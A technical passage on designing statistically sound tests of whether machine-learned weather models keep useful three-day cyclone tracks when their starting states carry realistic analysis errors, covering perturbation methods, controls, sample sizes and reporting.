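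A tester could compute these jumps for a learned model and a physics-based model that start from the same analyses. If the initial differences are similar but the learned model's jumps stay much smaller, it is probably damping them. Large jumps aren't always a fault. Lowry reports that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, initially shifted erratically from run to run, yet had substantially lower track errors than any competitor. Official forecasts shifted much less, but forecasters hold back changes until they are confident of a trend.

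### Upgrades and failures

Upgrading the assimilation system changes every starting state at once. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a version of its physics-based system with closer coupling between ocean and atmosphere and a better treatment of sea ice. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests before the switch, the new analyses made the forecasts of existing AIFS versions worse. Since ECMWF made the change to improve the analyses, the more likely cause is that they differed from the ones used in training, not that they were less accurate.

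The team therefore added five months of prototype analyses to the last stage of AIFS's training. When both versions started from the new analyses, the retrained version did better, but its errors in Arctic near-ground temperature were up to 30% higher than those of the old version started from the old analyses. This second comparison scored each version against its own analysis, so the model, the starting state and the reference all changed together. The decline in skill was less evident when the forecasts were scored against observations, which suggests that part of it came from the reference. Running the old version from both analyses and scoring it against the same observations would isolate the effect of the starting state.

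An earlier upgrade of the physics-based system had a more visible effect. Pinnington (2026) lists a change in the initial soil moisture after that upgrade as the first cause of a precipitation fault in AIFS, which its developers nicknamed "rain pox". *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) records that ECMWF released a corrected version in August 2025. Adding white noise to the main atmospheric variables would probably not have revealed this fault, because the trigger was a systematic shift in one slow-changing land variable.

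A tester can trace a failure like this by rerunning the bad forecast several times, each time replacing one group of variables with values from the older analysis. If using the older soil moisture values removes the fault, the starting state triggered it. If a physics-based model runs normally from the unaltered state, the weakness is in how the learned model responds to that state.

### Do experiments predict operational error?

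Good performance in a noise experiment would be more useful if it predicted smaller errors in daily forecasting. Neither the Florence study nor the typhoon experiments with FuXi tested this, and the verification by Cangialosi and colleagues and the benchmark by Chalumeau and colleagues don't include robustness scores. The link is therefore still an assumption. Models that do better in noise experiments could even have larger daily forecast errors, because a model can look robust by ignoring its starting state.

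A direct check would rank several models by their response to the same perturbations, rank them again by their real-time errors from a common analysis, and compare the two rankings. With six models, the correlation between the rankings would have to be at least about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. ECMWF's real-time runs of other developers' models would have suited this check, but ECMWF ended them with the May 2026 upgrade.

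## How to build an informative test

To test whether a learned model still predicts useful three-day cyclone tracks when its starting state contains realistic analysis errors, a forecasting centre needs a definition of failure, perturbations that resemble those errors, several controls and about 30 storms. The Florence experiment isn't enough to determine this, because Lizerbram and colleagues used one storm, one starting time and a kind of noise that real analyses don't contain.

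### A claim that can fail

The tester has to define "keeps" and "useful" numerically before running the model. For the 2025 Atlantic season, Cangialosi and colleagues give a mean official track error of 158 km at three days, compared with 544 km for CLIPER5. Here, a three-day forecast counts as a collapse if it misses by more than 544 km or if the storm disappears from it, because either makes the forecast of little use.

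The test must allow some loss of accuracy, because a model that responds correctly to worse initial conditions should be less accurate. ERA5 already contains errors, and adding an independent perturbation of the same size raises the total initial error by a factor of $\sqrt2$. If errors double daily, this is equivalent to losing half a day of lead time. Official track errors grew by about 2.2 km per hour around day three, so half a day corresponds to roughly 26 km.

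The claim could then be that perturbations as large as ERA5's own error raise the mean three-day track error by less than 50 km, and that fewer than 10% of runs collapse. A 50 km increase is equivalent to losing nearly a day of lead time. An increase close to zero would pass but would be suspicious, because the expected increase is 26 km.

Testers should select storms by a fixed rule. The hurricane centre scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both at the start and at the time being predicted. A tester could take every storm that meets this condition in seasons after the model's training period and start one forecast per storm, at the first 06:00 or 18:00 UTC after it reached tropical-storm strength. The Atlantic had only 13 tropical storms in 2025, so a sample of 30 would require several seasons or a second ocean. Pu and colleagues instead chose 12 long-lived typhoons,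 most of which their models forecast well. That choice suits a study of error growth, but in this test it would leave out the difficult storms.

### How ensemble systems draw their starting states

Ensemble systems also have to imitate analysis errors, so their methods are a natural source of perturbations. In the appendix to *GenCast*, a useful historical example, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) describe four methods they tried.

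The simplest setup started every ensemble member from the same ERA5 states. A deterministic model would produce identical forecasts, but GenCast draws random numbers at every step, so its members diverged. The results were fairly good.

Price and colleagues also considered starting each member from a different run of ERA5's ten-member assimilation ensemble. Those runs sample real uncertainty, but their grid is twice as coarse as the main analysis grid, and they tend to differ too little from each other.

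Combining the two sources gave GenCast its best results beyond the shortest lead times. If $m_k$ is one run of the assimilation ensemble and $\bar m$ the average of all of them, the starting state is

$$x_k = x_{\text{ERA5}} + (m_k - \bar m).$$

This keeps the detail of the main analysis and adds a realistic pattern of uncertainty. ECMWF builds its operational ensemble in a similar way but also adds singular vectors, which Price and colleagues could not easily obtain for ERA5.

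The last method added smooth random noise on top. Its standard deviation was 0.085 times that of the variable's six-hour changes, so a temperature that typically changes by 2 K in six hours received noise of 0.17 K. The team tried correlation lengths of 30, 480, 1,200 and 3,000 km. The shortest gave significantly worse forecasts, while the others differed little. They call this noise crude because it does not account for the day's weather or the balance between variables. Without it, GraphCast's ensemble had too little spread, and even with it the ensemble was overconfident. In GenCast, the same noise reduced skill at all but the smallest amplitudes.

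The noise that produces the best ensemble therefore depends on the model. If a model damps perturbations, tuning their size until the ensemble has enough spread will make them larger and hide the damping. The tester should instead set the size from what is known about analysis errors and keep it fixed.

Bred vectors, another common choice, raise the same problem because the model helps create them. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) describes the procedure for SFNO. The developers add a small disturbance to an earlier state, run the model with and without it, and subtract one forecast from the other. They rescale the difference in each hemisphere and repeat the process until they reach the starting time. They then add the result to the starting state to make one ensemble member and subtract it to make another. The target size is 0.35 times the model's 48-hour error, so a less accurate model gets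 larger perturbations. To compare two models fairly, a tester has to give both the same set of perturbations.

According to *Stochastically perturbed bred vectors in multi-scale systems* (2018), the size of a bred vector should ideally match the analysis error. But vectors of that size tend to collapse onto a single growing pattern, so even a large ensemble may contain little variety.

### Perturbations for the cyclone test

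The differences $m_k - \bar m$ between ERA5's ensemble members and their mean are a good basis for the main test. They are spatially correlated, and they change wind, temperature and geopotential together, as a real analysis error does. There are ten for each starting time, and they add up to zero, so on average they don't shift the starting state. Near a storm's core they are probably too smooth, because the ensemble's grid is coarse.

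Some models, such as GraphCast, take two input states, and a test needs to perturb both consistently. Independent errors of 0.5 K in two states six hours apart would create a false temperature change of about 0.7 K, which the model could treat as real weather.

Estimates of the right perturbation size vary by up to about a factor of two. Gupta and colleagues quote a spread in ERA5's ensemble of 0.34 K for temperature at 850 hPa and 0.74 m/s for the west–east wind at 500 hPa. In 2022, the starting state of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble differed from ERA5 by 0.71 K and 1.11 m/s. Running the test with the ensemble differences at their original size and again at double size roughly covers this range.

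The tester can use energy to match other perturbations to these. Leaving out surface pressure, the measure that Pu and colleagues used is

$$E = \tfrac12\,\overline{u'^2 + v'^2 + 3.7\,T'^2},$$

with wind changes $u'$ and $v'$ in m/s and temperature changes $T'$ in kelvin. If the ERA5 spread were the same at every level and in both wind components, $E$ would be about 0.76 m²/s². That is nearly twice the limit of 0.4 in their typhoon experiments.

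White noise of the same energy provides the mild end of the test range, since most of it averages out over the area that steers a storm. The severe end is the worst perturbation a search can find within the same energy limit. The search should target the 72-hour position, because Pu and colleagues found that a perturbation optimised for one lead time degrades the forecast less at others. If the model's gradients are unavailable, the method in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* needs only ordinary forecasts. A bad result from the worst case shows what could happen, but does not show how often it would.

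*On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* concludes that the size of perturbations matters more than their structure once they are spatially coherent and suitably scaled. The study compared four kinds of coherent perturbation, including bred vectors, in three learned models during August 2022. The kind of perturbation explained less than 10% of the variation in RMSE and CRPS, and the choice of model explained most of the rest. The kind of perturbation mattered more for ensemble spread, where it explained 30 to 50% of the variation for most variables on day one.

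That result is about average scores, so it doesn't contradict the typhoon experiments, in which structure made a large difference to individual storms. The amplitudes were also chosen to suit ensembles rather than to match analysis error. The smooth Gaussian noise had an amplitude of 0.35 times the climatological standard deviation. Where temperature has a standard deviation of 4 K, that is 1.4 K, about four times the ERA5 spread.

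### Controls

Each storm needs a set of comparison runs from the same date. With ten ensemble differences per storm, the learned model's runs could be:

| Starting state | Runs per storm | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5, unperturbed | 1 | Control run |
| ERA5 plus an ensemble difference | 10 | Main test |
| ERA5 plus twice that difference | 10 | Allows for larger analysis errors |
| ERA5 plus white noise | 10 | Mild bracket |
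| The same noisy states after a fixed smoothing filter | 10 | Comparison with simple smoothing |
| ERA5 after the same filter | 1 | Effect of missing fine detail |
| ERA5 plus the worst-case perturbation | 1 | Severe bracket |
| ERA5 plus the same pattern, moved elsewhere | 1 | Effect of the pattern's location |
| The model's own forecast from a day earlier | 1 | Response check |
| That forecast plus white noise | 1 | Response check |

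That makes 46 runs per storm and 1,380 for 30 storms. FourCastNet 3 produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one graphics processor, according to Gupta and colleagues. At that speed, 1,380 three-day forecasts take less than seven hours. The worst-case search, with 200 rounds per storm, adds 6,000 forecasts and as many gradient calculations.

Smoothing the noisy states provides the baseline that the Florence experiment lacked. Smoothing the unperturbed state checks for the weakness that Pangu-Weather showed when its input lacked fine detail. The test that moves the worst-case pattern to another location is modeled on the control that Baño-Medina and colleagues used for Xynthia.

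CLIPER5 provides the climatology and persistence baseline and needs no extra model runs. Its version for past storms uses best-track positions as input, and Cangialosi and colleagues note that its errors are substantially lower than those of the real-time version. The 544 km figure comes from the real-time version, so a baseline computed from best-track positions would be harder to beat.

The tester should also run a physics-based model from at least some of the same initial conditions, as Pu and colleagues did with WRF. Such a model needs far more computation, so these runs might cover only the control, two ensemble differences, the worst case and the day-old forecast.

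For a model that generates its own ensemble, the tester has to use the same random numbers in the control and perturbed runs, as Selz and Craig did with GenCast.

### Measures and missing storms

The outcome should depend on one measure, which here is the rise in 72-hour track error from the control run to the perturbed runs. A tester who examines 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Intensity, spectra and the distance between the perturbed and control storms are still worth reporting as secondary results.

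Cyclone track is a sensible thing to measure in a test of starting states. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* found that, across 88 cyclones, variation in the starting state was more consistently informative about track. Variation in the learned model was more often informative about intensity, though that link was weaker. Perturbing the start accounts for none of the uncertainty in the model itself, as *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* points out, so the scatter of the perturbed tracks does not show the full uncertainty of the forecast.

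The tester also needs a rule for runs in which the storm disappears, since leaving them out would bias the average. One solution is to count the run as a collapse and also enter CLIPER5's error for that forecast, because a forecaster without a usable track could fall back on CLIPER5.

A simpler measure would be the share of forecasts within 176 km of the storm's true position. The hurricane centre uses that radius for its 2026 Atlantic forecast cone at three days, because two-thirds of official errors from 2021 to 2025 were smaller. A lost storm would count as a miss. But reducing each distance to a yes or no discards information. With 30 storms and a true share of two-thirds, the standard error is almost 9 percentage points, so the measured share could easily be 55% or 75%.

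Cangialosi and colleagues report that a few very large misses, such as those for Philippe in 2023, pull the mean above the median at every lead time. The tester should therefore report the median and the 90th percentile as well as the mean.

### How many storms, how many runs

Let $e_{ij}$ be the track error for storm $i$ with random seed $j$. It has three parts,

$$e_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij},$$

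where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $a_i$ depends on how difficult the storm is, and $b_{ij}$ depends on the particular noise. If $a$ and $b$ have standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$, the average over $S$ storms with $R$ seeds each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{SR}.$$

More seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose errors vary by 150 km between storms and by 30 km between seeds:

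| Storms | Seeds per storm | Total runs | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 150 km |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 48 km |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 28 km |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 27 km |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 15 km |

Thirty seeds on one storm provide almost no information about other storms. The results won't reveal this problem, because a single storm provides no estimate of the variation between storms. The scatter among the seeds suggests a standard error of $30/\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5 km, which is 27 times too small.

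The deviations in the table are illustrative. Before choosing the number of storms, a tester can estimate a realistic $\sigma_s$ from the individual official forecast errors that the National Hurricane Center publishes for 1970 to 2025.

Comparing each perturbed run with its own control run improves precision, because much of the storm's difficulty affects both and cancels out. Suppose the rise in error varies by 40 km between storms and by 60 km between perturbations of the same storm. Thirty storms then give a standard error of 13 km with one perturbation each and 8 km with ten. Extra perturbations are now worth running. For a fixed budget, the best number per storm is

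$$R = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}},$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of preparing another storm and $c_r$ the cost of another run. If preparing a storm costs as much as 25 runs, the best number is one for the raw errors in the table and seven or eight for the paired differences.

With a standard error of 8 km, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 14 km above the measured rise. The model therefore meets the 50 km limit if its measured rise is 36 km or less. Finding that the rise is "not statistically significant" isn't enough, because a small, noisy test would produce that result for almost any model.

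If the tester uses several starting times per storm, resampling whole storms accounts for the errors that those forecasts share. The tester draws 30 storms at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, recalculates the mean rise, and does this several thousand times. The standard deviation of those means estimates the standard error.

### Rare collapses

An average can look good even if the model occasionally fails completely. If the true collapse rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no collapse in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

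$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 30 runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 10%. With no collapses in 300 runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%, and a single collapse in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

These limits assume that the runs are independent, but ten perturbations of the same storm are not. If $\rho$ is the correlation between collapses within a storm, the runs are worth about

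$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{SR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 30 storms with ten perturbations each, a clean record puts the collapse rate below 1% if $\rho = 0$, about 5.5% if $\rho = 0.5$ and 10% if $\rho = 1$. It is therefore enough for the 10% limit in the claim even if all runs of a storm would collapse together.

Thirty seeds on Florence could at best limit the collapse rate for Florence, from that starting time and with that kind of noise.

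This design cannot reliably detect much rarer failures. With sparse data, Adrian and colleagues found two failures in 1,432 forecasts. At that rate, there would be a two-in-three chance of finding no failures in 300 independent runs, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would require more than 2,100. Gathering that many independent storms would take decades. Testers concerned about such failures have to look for them deliberately, with worst-case searches or starting states that have caused problems before.

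### Useful damping or lost sensitivity

Lizerbram and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing they observed could suppress sensitivity to finer features. To distinguish useful smoothing from lost sensitivity, the tester can add a difference to the initial conditions that real observations support and check whether the forecast changes as it should.

The day-old forecast in the table of runs provides such a difference, much as consecutive real-time forecasts do. Let $x_f$ be the model's own 24-hour forecast for the starting time, and let $d$ be the analysis for that time minus $x_f$. The control run starts from the analysis, which is $x_f + d$. The tester also adds white noise with the same energy as $d$ to $x_f$ and compares the effect of the noise with the effect of $d$.

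Suppose that in the learned model, the noise moves the storm's 72-hour position by 15 km and the observed difference moves it by 110 km. If the observed difference moves the storm by 120 km in a physics-based model, the learned model is filtering out noise selectively, which is useful. If the observed difference instead moves the learned model's storm by only 20 km, the model has probably lost sensitivity, and its tolerance of noise is no advantage.

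The direction of the change matters as well. For each storm, let $m$ be the movement of the forecast position, as an arrow on the map, when $d$ is added. Let $c$ be the movement that would have taken the old forecast to the storm's true position. Over all storms, calculate

$$g = \frac{\sum m\cdot c}{\sum m\cdot m}.$$

If the new forecast makes the best use of the observations, its remaining error, $c - m$, is unrelated to the change, $m$. The sum of $m\cdot(c-m)$ is then zero on average, so $g$ is about 1. A value well above 1 means the forecasts moved in the right direction but not far enough. For example, $g$ is 1.5 if they typically moved 60 km when 90 km was needed. A value between 0 and 1 means they moved too far or partly in the wrong direction, and a value near 0 means the changes had no useful relation to the truth.

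Thirty storms give only a rough estimate of $g$. If the remaining error is typically 100 km and the movement 50 km in each direction (west–east and south–north), the standard error is about 0.26. A test with that precision can detect a model that moves its storms half as far as it should, but not one that moves them four-fifths as far. Older forecasts would give larger differences and a more precise estimate, though those differences would resemble analysis errors less.

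A bad analysis also lowers $g$, even if the AI model responds correctly, because it moves the forecast without good reason. Calculating $g$ for the physics-based model from the same pairs of states helps to separate analysis errors from errors in the AI model's response. A cleaner version, which takes more work, would use two analyses of the same time, one made with aircraft measurements near the storm and one without.

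### Reporting every run

Before running the test, the tester should write down the claim, the rule for choosing storms, the perturbation sizes and the main measure. The tester should then publish the result of every run, because showing only a typical run can hide serious failures. For each noise level in their track maps, Lizerbram and colleagues show the run with the median track error. If three of the 30 runs had lost the storm, that map would look much the same.

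A table with one row per run is enough to record the results. It should list the storm, starting time, type and size of perturbation, random seed, 72-hour error and whether the storm disappeared. It should also include runs that crashed or produced absurd values, because the test is meant to find these failures. If a software mistake makes some runs invalid, the tester should repeat the whole group, including the runs that looked good. Lizerbram and colleagues published their code, so another team could start by extending their experiment to more storms.
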